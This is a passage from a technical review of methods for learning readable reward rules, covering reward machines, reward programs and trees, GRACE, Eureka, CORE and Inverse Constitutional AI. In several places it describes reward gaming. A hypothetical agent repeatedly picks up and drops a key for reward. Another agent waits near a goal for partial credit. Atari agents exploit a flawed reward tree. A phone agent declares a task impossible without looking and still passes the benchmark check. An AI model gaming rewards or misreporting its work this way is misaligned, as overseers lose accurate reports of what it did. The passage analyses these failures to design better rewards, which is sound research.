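is enough, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is an upper limit on the number of machine nodes. If a candidate machine fits all histories up to this length, longer ones cannot rule it out. The proof runs the true machine and the candidate side by side. At any moment, the situation consists of the robot's cell, the node of the true machine and the node of the candidate, so there are at most |S| × u × u situations. A longer history must visit one of them twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves both machines where they would have ended anyway. Any conflict that appears in long histories therefore also appears in short ones. The resulting machine is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that it leads to the same behaviour in that environment.

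For four nodes and sixteen cells, the formula gives 256 steps, far more than exhaustive search could handle. At nine steps there were 382,000 histories and more than 414 million conflicting pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Nine steps happened to be enough in both tasks, one of which was to carry goods between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. In the other task, the patrol described earlier, the algorithm chose its questions and needed only 292,000 pairs at 13 steps.

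The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact policy. Recordings provide only estimates of the action probabilities, and two estimates nearly always differ slightly by chance. A learner that treated every difference as a conflict would add unnecessary nodes. Shehab and colleagues refer to earlier work on estimation with known labels and describe their framework as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution.

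Even when the algorithm learns a perfect machine, it doesn't name the labels. It can show that four cells share a label and that entering them changes the machine's node, but a person has to look at the cells and recognise a danger zone. This is quick on a 4-by-4 grid. It would be much harder if the states were camera images, and the machine would not be readable until someone did it.

### Queries, counterexamples and logic programs

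Other methods learn a machine through queries about event sequences. L*, a classic algorithm for learning automata, uses two kinds of query. The first requests the verdict on a particular sequence, such as whether opening the door without the key succeeds. Once there are enough answers to build a machine, the second submits that machine to a teacher, who either confirms it or returns a sequence for which its verdict is wrong.

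The environment can do part of the teacher's job by supplying counterexamples. Suppose an agent in the maze has a machine that rewards opening the door at any time. The agent goes straight to the door and receives no reward, so the sequence "door" is a counterexample, and the next machine needs a state for having the key. Many methods for learning reward machines relearn the machine whenever a run contradicts it. But these counterexamples depend on what the agent does. Parac and colleagues point out that an agent already exploiting a machine mostly produces runs close to the best path, and may rarely produce the failures and detours that would reveal other mistakes.

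Their own method, Prob-IRM, uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a short logic program that explains a set of examples. Facts in the program state which machine states an arrow connects, and rules state which events block it. Fixed background rules then run the machine on a recorded sequence and work out whether it accepts, rejects or does neither. In a setting without noise the program has to get every example right. Prob-IRM instead gives each example a penalty and minimises

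length of the program + penalties of the examples it gets wrong

so it can ignore a doubtful example if explaining it would take too many extra conditions.

### When the labels are wrong

Doubtful examples are common even with good sensors. Parac and colleagues describe a robot whose coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, in an office where 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. Over 10,800 visits to random cells, the robot is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the sensor detects coffee on 198 of those visits. It also gives 106 false alarms in the other 10,600 visits, so only 65 percent of its 304 detections are real.

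Prob-IRM uses these probabilities to sample ten possible event sequences from each recording and learns from all of them. It also gives the agent a running estimate of which state the machine is in. The agent gains reward when the estimated probability of success rises and loses it when the estimated probability of failure rises. The method assumes there is no uncertainty about when a run has ended or whether it succeeded.

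In office tasks such as fetching coffee, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent given a correct handwritten machine, except on the hardest task with the noisiest sensors. It also solved tasks in a continuous world where the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order of colours. An earlier method that assumes its labels are correct did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. So readable machines can be learned from imperfect labels, but the tasks have to be short. When Parac and colleagues set all sensors to 80 percent confidence and lengthened the sequence of locations to visit, performance was high up to three locations, began to fall at four and collapsed at five. If each detection is right 80 percent of the time, all five are right only about a third of the time, so clean examples of success become scarce.

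In another test they replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 runs. The weakest classifier was the one for decorations, which the agent had to avoid. Its average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.59, compared with 0.94 for coffee. Agents with the correct handwritten machine ended up below their best performance, as did agents with the learned machine, so a correct rule didn't make up for poor detection.

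When all the relevant simulated sensors were noisy at once, the learned machine outperformed the correct one. With the correct machine, false detections of coffee and the office gradually add up to a belief that the task is finished, and the run ends too early. With the learned machine, this belief builds up more slowly. The learned machine was a better training reward partly because it had adapted to the sensors' errors, but this also makes it a worse description of the task, and someone who read it to find out what the designers wanted could be misled.

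### What the restriction buys, and what it costs

The main benefit is that a computer can check every possible run, although someone still has to state correctly what it should check. The maze allows infinitely many runs but has only finitely many combinations of cell and machine state, so a program can follow every possible move between them and look for a path that earns the reward without the key. This method is called model checking. A program can also compare a learned machine with a handwritten one by running them side by side, as in the proof of the length bound, and return a shortest sequence on which they disagree. Two machines with four states each have only sixteen pairs of states to explore.

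The restriction also makes it possible to learn from very few examples, such as the five demonstrations of the drying rule. But much of that efficiency comes from the vocabulary the learner is given. In the drying experiment, it received four colours, three of which appear in the target rule. For the dinner-table task, researchers had already defined what counted as a fork in place or a wrist too close to the centrepiece. Without a proposition for the centrepiece, the learner could not have found the clause about it from any number of demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues remove this dependence, but only for an environment with a small, finite set of states and an expert whose policy they know.

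The search grows quickly as the vocabulary gets larger. Eight dining pieces can be placed on the table in 40,320 orders, and the learner must also consider which pieces are required. In simulations with four or five places to visit, Shah and colleagues report average run times of 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. For Prob-IRM, learning the machine took less than 1 percent of the training time on the simple coffee tasks. When the task was to visit four locations in order with 80 percent sensor confidence, learning the machine took 27 percent of the training time on average and 75 percent in the worst case.

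Most of the evidence comes from small simulated worlds. The grids used by Shehab and colleagues, DISS, and Parac and colleagues have 16, 64 and 108 cells. The dinner-table experiment used a real table, but it relied on motion capture and a known list of objects. None of these experiments involved text written by a language model. A formula such as "the answer never gives a dosage before asking about allergies" is easy to write, but its labelling function would have to recognise dosages and questions in free text, and it would make errors like those of the trained classifiers.

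These languages cannot express some aims. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a yes/no formula cannot express "run as fast as possible", although it can sometimes produce the same behaviour, for instance when the goal is to win a race in which every extra step risks losing. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can check that a robot returned as many tools as it borrowed only if there is a limit on how many it can borrow, whereas a program can use a counter.

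## Can reward rules be learned as programs or decision trees?

Programs can express more than finite automata can, but there are enormously many possible programs, and most are useless as rewards. Researchers keep the search manageable by writing most of the program by hand, allowing only a small tree of yes/no tests, or having a language model propose whole programs.

### Programs with holes

In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), an engineer writes a sketch, which is a program with some numbers missing, and demonstrations determine those numbers. In the paper's DoorKey task, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. The sketch for this task looks roughly like this in simplified Python, with the missing numbers named `h1` to `h5`:

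```python
def reward(event, history):
    if event == "reach goal":
        return h1
    if event == "unlock door":
        return h2
    if event == "close door":
        closings = history.count("close door")
        return h3 if h2 + h3 * closings >= 0 else 0
    if "unlock door" not in history:
        if event == "pick up key":
            return h4
        if event == "drop key":
            return h5
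    return 0
```

Counting how often the agent closes the door keeps the total penalty for closing it from exceeding the reward for unlocking it. Without that limit, an agent early in training might learn to avoid the door altogether.

The engineer also writes constraints on the holes. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 4 for picking up the key and −3 for dropping it. It could then gain 1 each time it picks up and drops the key, and repeat this instead of going to the goal. The constraint h4 + h5 ≤ 0 prevents this by requiring the two rewards to sum to at most zero. Other constraints make the goal worth at least as much as any other event and prevent a positive reward for closing the door.

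Because of the `if` statements, the usual gradient methods can't adjust the holes directly, so Zhou and Li search by sampling:

1. A neural network proposes a bell curve over the hole values, and the program at its centre trains an agent.
2. A second network learns to tell the agent's runs from the expert's.
3. The method samples more programs from the curve and moves it towards those that would lead the second network to confuse the two, with a penalty if the central program breaks a constraint.

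With reward programs learned from ten demonstrations, agents learned DoorKey in fewer steps than with the standard reward, which is given only at the goal. Two methods that learn neural rewards from demonstrations got returns close to zero. One demonstration worked as well as ten in DoorKey and in a harder task with several rooms. In the hardest task, where green balls block the doors and boxes hide the keys, performance changed little with six demonstrations but dropped sharply with fewer. The learned programs also worked in larger versions of all three tasks. For example, programs learned in a two-room task worked in a nine-room version.

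Because the engineer had already supplied the events, conditions and constraints, Zhou and Li tested how much the demonstrations contributed by filling the holes with random values that satisfied the constraints. In a larger DoorKey grid, these random rewards still beat the standard one, though the learned values did best. In the task with several rooms, agents with random values needed more experience than agents with the standard reward. So the demonstrations did matter, but only for choosing the numbers, which can't add something the engineer left out, such as the lava.

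### Trees learned from preferences

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, learn the conditions as well. An ordinary decision tree sends each input left or right at every test until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In a differentiable tree each test is gradual, and sends an input x to the left with probability

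p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, w and b are learned, and β controls how sharp the test is. The reward is an average over all the leaves,

r(x) = Σ P(leaf | x) · v(leaf)

where v is the reward at a leaf and P is the probability of reaching it. A small change in w or b changes this average slightly, so ordinary neural-network training can fit the whole tree to preference pairs, using the same formula for choices as before.

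After training, the tree can give either this soft average or a hard reward, which is the value of the most probable leaf. In a tree with one test and leaves worth 0 and 1, a state that reaches the better leaf with probability 0.6 has a soft reward of 0.6 and a hard reward of 1. If the state improves and the probability rises to 0.9, the hard reward stays at 1 but the soft reward rises to 0.9, giving the agent a signal that it is moving in the right direction. However, a person can trace a hard reward back to a few tests, while a soft reward from a tree with sixteen leaves mixes the values of all sixteen.

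Using the hard tree did not lower agents' scores in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. Kalra and Brown labelled pairs of random runs with a rule that required the pole to stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, then fitted a tree with three tests to those labels. Agents trained on the tree's hard reward scored a perfect 200, compared with 191 for the soft reward and 156 for a neural reward model.

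The tree nevertheless lacked the half of the rule about the cart's position. Its tests depended almost entirely on the pole's angle, because in random runs the pole nearly always falls before the cart leaves the track. Kalra and Brown could see this flaw in a plot of each test before training any agent. When they started the cart at the edge of the track, agents trained on the hard tree scored 8, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the neural reward model scored 21 because it had the same flaw, but Kalra and Brown had to train an agent to find it.

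Reward trees are harder to use with images. Kalra and Brown used a grid whose cells showed handwritten digits from 0 to 3, with the digit's value as the reward. Policies trained on a tree with three tests got 98 percent of the best possible return with soft rewards and 95 percent with hard ones. With all ten digits, the figures were 97 and 93 percent, but the tree had fifteen tests, and they found it hard to tell how it sorted the digits.

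For two Atari games, the researchers made each test in the tree a small convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. Such a test has no readable condition, so they compared the frames it sent left and right with the highest probability and guessed what distinguished the two groups. In Breakout, the tree apparently rewarded missing bricks instead of the moment when the ball hits one. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward to frames with the yellow flash that marks a destroyed ship, probably because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. The trained agents moved to one end of the screen and never fired. Agents with a neural reward model did the same, so the tree didn't prevent the error, but the researchers could spot it in the tree before training.

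The choice between soft and hard rewards mattered more in these games. Kalra and Brown averaged the middle half of the results. In Breakout, the average was 49 for the neural reward model, 29 for the best soft tree and 17 for the best hard tree. In Beam Rider, the averages were 255, 95 and 64, respectively. They suspect that hard rewards were too sparse to learn from.

### GRACE: programs written by a language model

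In GRACE, a system by Sapora and colleagues, a language model writes the entire reward as Python code, without needing a sketch or a fixed tree, and an evolutionary search improves the code. The language model doesn't get the true reward, and in the experiments it got no description of the environment. The reward program can, however, read the agent's instruction, such as "set a timer 6 hours from now".

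First, the model writes an initial set of reward functions from some of the expert recordings. It can also pick out the recorded states that complete the task. The remaining expert states then serve as bad examples, along with the random policy's states.

Each program r then gets a fitness score,

f(r) = average of ln D(s) over good states + average of ln(1 − D(s)) over bad states

with

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

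D can be read as the program's estimate that a state came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability for the action taken. Suppose this probability is 0.5. A program that gives good states 2 and bad states −3 has D = 0.94 for the good ones and 0.09 for the bad ones, so its fitness is about −0.16. A program that gives every state 0 has a fitness of −1.5. The best conceivable fitness is 0. (Sapora and colleagues also report results as a "fitness of 1.0". This must be a different measure, and they describe it as giving every expert state a higher reward than every negative one.)

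The search is more likely to pick fitter programs to modify. The language model receives a program's code, some states the program scored badly and the rewards it gave them, then writes a corrected version. The model can also write a debugging function that prints intermediate values. After each round, the search keeps only the fittest programs. The listed settings are a population of 20 programs and 100 rounds.

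Finally, GRACE trains an agent for a limited time, using the best program as the reward. It adds the agent's runs to the bad examples, since they are likely to include mistakes that neither the expert nor the random policy made, and then resumes the search. Sapora and colleagues used this step only in the MuJoCo experiments, where they repeated it ten times.

In one published example of these corrections, the agent has to reach an object. An early program gave the full reward whenever no matching object was visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. The later version gives no reward in that case and requires the object to be directly in front of the agent. Michaud and colleagues had to use edited images to uncover nearly the same mistake, but here the condition can be read in a line of code with a comment beside it.

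### What GRACE achieved

BabyAI is a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used twenty levels, including three they designed. With eight expert recordings per task, the learned programs perfectly separated expert from negative states on recordings the search had not used. With enough expert recordings, the programs reached 95 percent accuracy using only one negative recording.

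They then trained agents on the learned rewards. For comparison, they also trained agents on the true reward, which is given only for success, and with GAIL, which trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and uses the network's output as the reward. They gave GAIL 2,000 expert recordings per task because it almost always failed with eight. The table gives success rates for some of the levels.

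| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 recordings | GRACE, 8 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pickup | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all twenty levels, with a tiny fraction of the recordings. It did poorly on all three new levels, but agents with the true reward almost always failed on two of them as well, so those two results are weak evidence about the learned rewards. The third, OpenMatchingDoor, is a better test. The agent has to find a key, note its colour and open the door of the same colour. Agents managed this 79 percent of the time with the true reward and 35 percent with the learned one.

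In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the state is a list of numbers describing a robot's body. On Hopper, GRACE's return of 2,143 was close to the 2,212 achieved with the true reward. GRACE also beat neural baselines trained on 200 recordings on both Hopper and Ant. On Humanoid, which has the largest state of the four robots, GRACE's returns of 5,809 and 5,921, with two different language models, were below the neural baselines' 6,521 and 6,512. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about long arrays of numbers written as text. The search also took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

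The Android experiment used 28 recordings of people setting a timer or operating a stopwatch in the Clock app. The negative recordings came from other apps, such as Calculator and Settings. A program that only detected the Clock app would reject all of those, so the perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. A more precise program was needed only if the language model also classified unfinished steps in the experts' own recordings as negative examples. Sapora and colleagues also trained agents on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, but they report only average success, which doesn't show whether all three rewards worked.

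### Why separating the examples is not enough

GRACE's rewards classified recorded states perfectly in BabyAI, but agents trained on them in OpenMatchingDoor succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the test recordings come from experts and random agents, while an agent in training visits states that neither produces. For OpenTwoDoors, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the doors were opened. In SortColors, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where. Random agents rarely get far enough to open two doors in the wrong order, so the examples contained few near misses. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant negative recording easily fixes such errors, but someone has to notice that one is missing, or the agent has to make the mistake during training.

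Agents can also fail to learn from a correct reward. In OpenDoorLoc, agents trained on the true reward, which is correct by definition, succeeded only 39 percent of the time. That reward gives nothing until the agent succeeds, which may rarely happen by chance. GRACE's reward gave partial credit along the way, and agents trained on it always succeeded. When a reward has high accuracy but agents don't learn from it, GRACE shows the language model complete expert runs with the reward at each step and prompts it to write a version that rises steadily. In OpenTwoDoors, agents got stuck with a correct reward but solved the task after this change.

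Partial credit can also reward an agent more for waiting near the goal than for reaching it, a risk that accuracy doesn't measure. The later version of the program for reaching an object gives 100 for success and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the object. An agent that stands beside the object (d = 1) without facing it earns 0.5 per step. Episodes last at most 100 steps and end on success, so waiting earns at most 50 and finishing is better. If success were worth 10, waiting would be better, though the program would still separate the examples perfectly. Anyone who reads the code and knows the episode length can work this out.

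### Eureka and the need for a score

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests reward functions by training agents on them. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) describe the process in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. A language model reads the environment's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one and measures how well the agent does. It then gives the model a summary of the training, including how each component of the reward changed, and the model writes the next batch. Eureka looks for the reward r that maximises F(L(r)), where L(r) is the agent that results from training on r and F measures performance on the task.

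This favored code that was useful for training, and according to Cardenoso and Caarls, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most tasks. But someone has to define F first. If the task is to run fast, F can be the robot's speed, and Eureka searches for a reward that teaches running. If nobody can write down what good performance is, Eureka can't choose between its candidates. GRACE needs only examples, but its fitness formula doesn't measure how well an agent will learn.

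Cardenoso and Caarls try to remove the need for F by using language models to generate the performance measures from the task description. They report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, but also that the average candidate fails, so their system needs several runs to find a good one. The generated measure is itself a proxy, and an error in the language model's interpretation of the task could affect both the reward and the measure.

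### CORE: checking the steps of a computer task

*CORE* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate websites and phone apps. Its programs, called label functions, each check whether a recorded run completed a specific step. To create them, a template first turns each action in a demonstration into a sentence, such as "Click the link 'Add to Wish List'". A language model then selects the steps that matter for the goal, and a small code-writing model turns each one into a Python function built from a fixed set of commands.

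A checker based on a single demonstration would reject other valid ways to do the task. CORE therefore stores the label functions in a graph, which begins as a single path. If a new run passes only some of the functions but the benchmark's own success check accepts it, CORE writes functions for that run and adds them as another path. The agent then trains on runs that pass every function along at least one path.

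An AndroidWorld task shows why an agent's steps may be worth checking. The task involved recipes with black garlic, and the app contained none. The benchmark accepted an agent that declared the task impossible without looking, while the label functions required the agent to open the app and search first.

After three rounds of training, success on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks, rose from 8.2 percent for plain imitation to 11.8 percent, and on AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks from 2.6 to 14.2 percent. It is less clear that the learned rules caused these gains. Wang and colleagues also trained an agent using only the benchmark's success check. After one round, CORE beat this agent by 10.8 to 10.1 percent on the web tasks, a difference of six tasks, and by 10.3 to 9.5 percent on the phone tasks, a difference of one.

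The scores on supposedly unseen tasks also need caution, because some of those tasks may have entered training. According to the paper's pseudocode, CORE runs the agent on the whole benchmark after each round and adds newly solved tasks to its pool. This could have affected the phone result, where success rose from one of 35 test tasks to five. CORE also relies on the success check to identify newly solved tasks, as it does when it extends the graph. Like Eureka, it therefore needs an outside definition of success, even though its label functions come from demonstrations.

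### Large inputs and long programs

None of these programs reads raw images. CORE works on sentences about actions, and GRACE's Android rewards read a text description of the screen. Sapora and colleagues say that a goal like "navigate to the cat" is hard to program because nobody can write a short test for "cat". They suggest letting the program call a ready-made image classifier or leaving one component to a small neural network, though neither the classifier nor the network would be readable.

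In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) keep event detection readable too, at least for simulated physics. A language model writes short programs that detect events such as "ball rolls over obstacle" in records of each object's position. The search scores a detector higher if its output is similar for similar simulations and differs from that of existing detectors, and lower if the program is long or slow. The score uses no labelled examples of the event, so a high score doesn't confirm that a detector named "bounce" responds to bounces.

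GRACE's fitness formula doesn't penalize length, and its programs can be long. The published reward for setting a timer has about 220 lines, most of which extract times from text. A careful reader could find at least one mistake in them. If the instruction has no digits, the program defaults to one minute, so an agent asked for a timer of "half an hour" would get the full reward for setting one minute.

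The Hopper reward is much shorter, at 36 lines, but it uses "feature 0" and "feature 5" with no explanation of what they measure. The code specifies the reward exactly, but its comments, which are the part most people would read, are inaccurate. One describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the line beside it adds twice the smaller of 0 and that feature. For a value of −1 this is a penalty of 2, and a later line subtracts another 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The total penalty for a value of +1 is only 2, so the code penalizes negative values more than equally large positive ones, the reverse of what the comments describe.

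### How much does the language model already know?

Eight recordings are too few to identify one program among all those possible in Python, so choosing a sensible one requires other information. Sapora and colleagues credit the language model's prior knowledge and reasoning. This knowledge includes the fact that people who open the timer screen usually want to set a timer, and the model can extract the requested time from the instruction. In effect, the model's knowledge replaces the grammar or template of earlier methods, but nobody can inspect it to see which rules it excludes or makes less likely.

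The model may also have seen code for BabyAI's tasks in its training data, since the benchmark has been public since 2018. Sapora and colleagues designed three new levels for this reason, but they don't settle whether the model relied on prior exposure, because even training on the true reward failed on two of them. The MuJoCo results are better evidence that the search contributes. There the model had to compare statistics of expert and negative states, and the rewards for Hopper and Ant still produced strong agents.

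Prior knowledge helps with typical tasks but may mislead on unusual ones. A person who wants two doors opened often doesn't care about the order, and the programs for OpenTwoDoors tended to leave the order out. A direct test would use tasks with unexpected rules, such as opening any door except the one that matches the key, or would scramble the numbers that represent objects and colours. If eight recordings were still enough, we could attribute more of the success to the examples.

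## Can plain-language principles be extracted from preference data?

Politeness and evasiveness are hard to test in code, so researchers often write the rule for judging chatbot answers as a list of plain-language principles and have a language model apply them.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how to train a chatbot from a list of written principles, without human labels of harmful answers. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite each answer. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model used the principles to choose between them. These choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, trained a preference model, whose scores became the reward. Anyone can read the principles,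 but the reward comes from a network trained partly on a language model's interpretations of them.

### From labels back to principles

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) starts with the choices and looks for the constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a compression problem. They want a list of at most n principles that lets a judge reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

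1. A language model sees a preference pair with its label and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A second prompt asks for bad traits that the annotator may have favoured, because one prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The algorithm picks one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
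4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. The algorithm drops principles that do not help, or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

Steps 4 and 5 matter most. When Findeis and colleagues skipped them and chose principles at random, accuracy on one synthetic dataset fell from 87 to 52 percent.

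That dataset was one of three with known principles, each containing 30 pairs. Its annotator preferred cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In the second dataset, the annotator preferred truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels. The researchers also used human choices from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions; Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots; and PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. The table compares a judge model given a constitution with the same model choosing the "best" answer without one.

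| Data | Pairs tested | No constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | 30 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, usual values | 30 | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, usual values reversed | 30 | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, first user | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, second user | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% |
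| PRISM, group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% |

On the synthetic data, the constitutions often came close to the true principles. In the table, only the AlpacaEval results come from pairs that the algorithm had not used to write the constitution. For the two Chatbot Arena users, the improvement is about one pair for one user and half a pair for the other.

On the original AlpacaEval labels, the constitution made the judge slightly worse. The judge's preferences already matched most of the annotators', and the short list of principles replaced some of them. On the reversed labels, the constitution helped a great deal, raising agreement to 66.4 percent, but reversing every verdict of the judge without a constitution gave 72.3 percent. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrarian principles can push a model into an "opposite persona" that picks the worse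 answer even where no principle applies. If so, some of the 66.4 percent comes from the judge reversing its own preferences rather than from applying the principles.

A neural reward model was the only baseline that could also learn from the labels. Trained on 324 pairs and tested on another 324, it reproduced 50 percent of the reversed labels, compared with 61.5 percent for GPT-4o with a constitution. The researchers expect that a reward model trained on a large dataset could do better, so the constitution's advantage may disappear with more data.

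Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, tested ICAI on a harder synthetic problem. They took five principles from Anthropic's constitution and had GPT-4o rewrite bad answers to follow one of them. ICAI's constitution reproduced 92 percent of the labels on 50 new pairs. On real human labels about harmlessness, it reproduced 61 percent, while a constitution about cats, colours and ice cream reproduced 57 percent on the same pairs. Henneking and Beger's two improved versions of ICAI did no better on the real labels.

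They also found that ICAI's principles were often too specific. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). Later steps select principles without rewriting them, so an overly specific principle can take the place of a more general one.

### Who applies the constitution?

A list of principles, like a rubric without weights, doesn't specify what to do when two of them conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the process into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator determines which response in each pair each principle favors, and an executor applies the constitution to reach a verdict. In ICAI the executor is a judge that reads the whole list, so the reported accuracy measures the constitution and the judge together.

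They use two measures for a single principle:

- *Coverage* is the share of pairs on which the principle votes at all.
- *Accuracy* is the share of those votes that match the label.

A principle that votes on 40 of 400 pairs and matches the label on 30 of those 40 has a coverage of 10 percent and an accuracy of 75 percent. A whole constitution's reconstruction accuracy is the share of all pairs on which the executor's verdict matches the label. The agreement between two executors is the share of pairs on which they give the same verdict, whether or not it is correct.

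Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a wool coat. Answer A gives eight detailed steps, and answer B is two sentences long. The constitution has two principles, with these accuracies on the training pairs:

- Select the response that gives concrete steps (62 percent).
- Select the more concise response (66 percent).

The first principle votes for A and the second for B. A priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies, so it picks B. A majority vote is tied, and Clifford and colleagues break ties in favour of answer A. The two executors therefore choose different answers from the same text and votes. If the two answers swapped places, the majority vote would pick the other one.

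Suppose we add a third principle, "Select the response with specific details", with an accuracy of 60 percent. Although it nearly duplicates the first, it gives the detailed answer a two-to-one majority in either position. The short answer still wins the priority vote, and a judge could choose either answer.

### What ICAI+ changes

Clifford and colleagues also introduce ICAI+, which improves the discovery step. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and drops those with very low coverage or an accuracy below about 55 percent. A language model then rewrites any remaining candidate with an accuracy below about 65 percent, using examples of pairs the candidate got right and wrong. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. For example, one prefers concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

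An exception like this can settle the wine-stain conflict. If the user had asked for a quick answer, the principles about steps and details would no longer apply. Only the concision principle would count, so B would win under both majority and priority voting.

The researchers compared ICAI and ICAI+ on all 18 combinations of three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six language models. Each constitution had 30 principles, selected to maximise the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs. The executors included a decision tree and LightGBM, which combines many small trees. The table gives average results on new pairs.

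| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

ICAI+ raised the judge's accuracy by only one point, within the margin of error of about two points. It raised the majority vote's accuracy by almost four points, nearly to the judge's level. This helps anyone who wants a rule they can check, because the way a majority vote combines principles is fully visible.

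With ICAI's principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6 percent of pairs. Given their average accuracies, the judge alone must have matched the label on 15.2 percent of all pairs, and the majority vote alone on 11.4 percent. With ICAI+, they disagreed on 21.6 percent of pairs, and the corresponding figures were 11.25 and 10.35 percent. The labels therefore give little reason to prefer one over the other, but the choice changes the verdict on more than a fifth of pairs.

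Part of ICAI's problem was overfitting. Its majority vote scored 69.5 percent on the training pairs, better than the judge, but almost nine points lower on new pairs. In one constitution for AlpacaEval, half of the principles voted on no more than about two of the 520 training pairs. The constitution's principles averaged 88 percent accuracy on the training pairs and 59 percent on new ones. A principle that votes on two pairs has a one-in-four chance of getting both right by guessing, so a search through many candidates will find plenty that do.

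Principles with high coverage and accuracy don't necessarily make a useful constitution either, because two of them may mean the same thing, in which case the second adds little. Clifford and colleagues found that ranking principles by their individual scores led to repetitive constitutions, although these reproduced new labels about as well as more varied ones did.

The decision tree did worst because a majority vote requires a very large tree. A tree can express a priority vote over 29 principles with 59 leaves, but it needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 to reproduce a majority vote exactly, because no single principle settles the result and the tree has to distinguish many combinations of votes. This matters for interpretability because a person can immediately understand "count the votes", but not the equivalent decision tree.

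### Different models, different principles

The votes depend on which model is the annotator. When two different models both considered an ICAI principle relevant to a pair, they voted for the same answer 72 percent of the time. The figure was 73 percent with ICAI+, so clearer principles hardly helped. A single model that repeated the task agreed with itself about 81 percent of the time, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling. Some of the disagreement between models therefore comes from inconsistency within each model, but the models also seem to interpret the same words differently.

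This also affects whether a constitution works with other models. Findeis and colleagues gave several judge models the best constitution for the reversed AlpacaEval labels. GPT-4o, which had written it, reproduced 70 percent of the labels, compared with about 59 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 60 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. Both Claude models did much better with the constitution than without it, so part of its meaning carried over.

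Different models also find different principles in the same data. In one comparison on PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's list included inviting the user to say more and giving advice on managing cash flow. Judges reproduced 65.7 percent of new labels with DeepSeek's list and 66.0 percent with GPT-4o-mini's. The labels support both lists about equally well, so reading one list isn't enough to tell what the annotators valued.

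### Features that predict preferences

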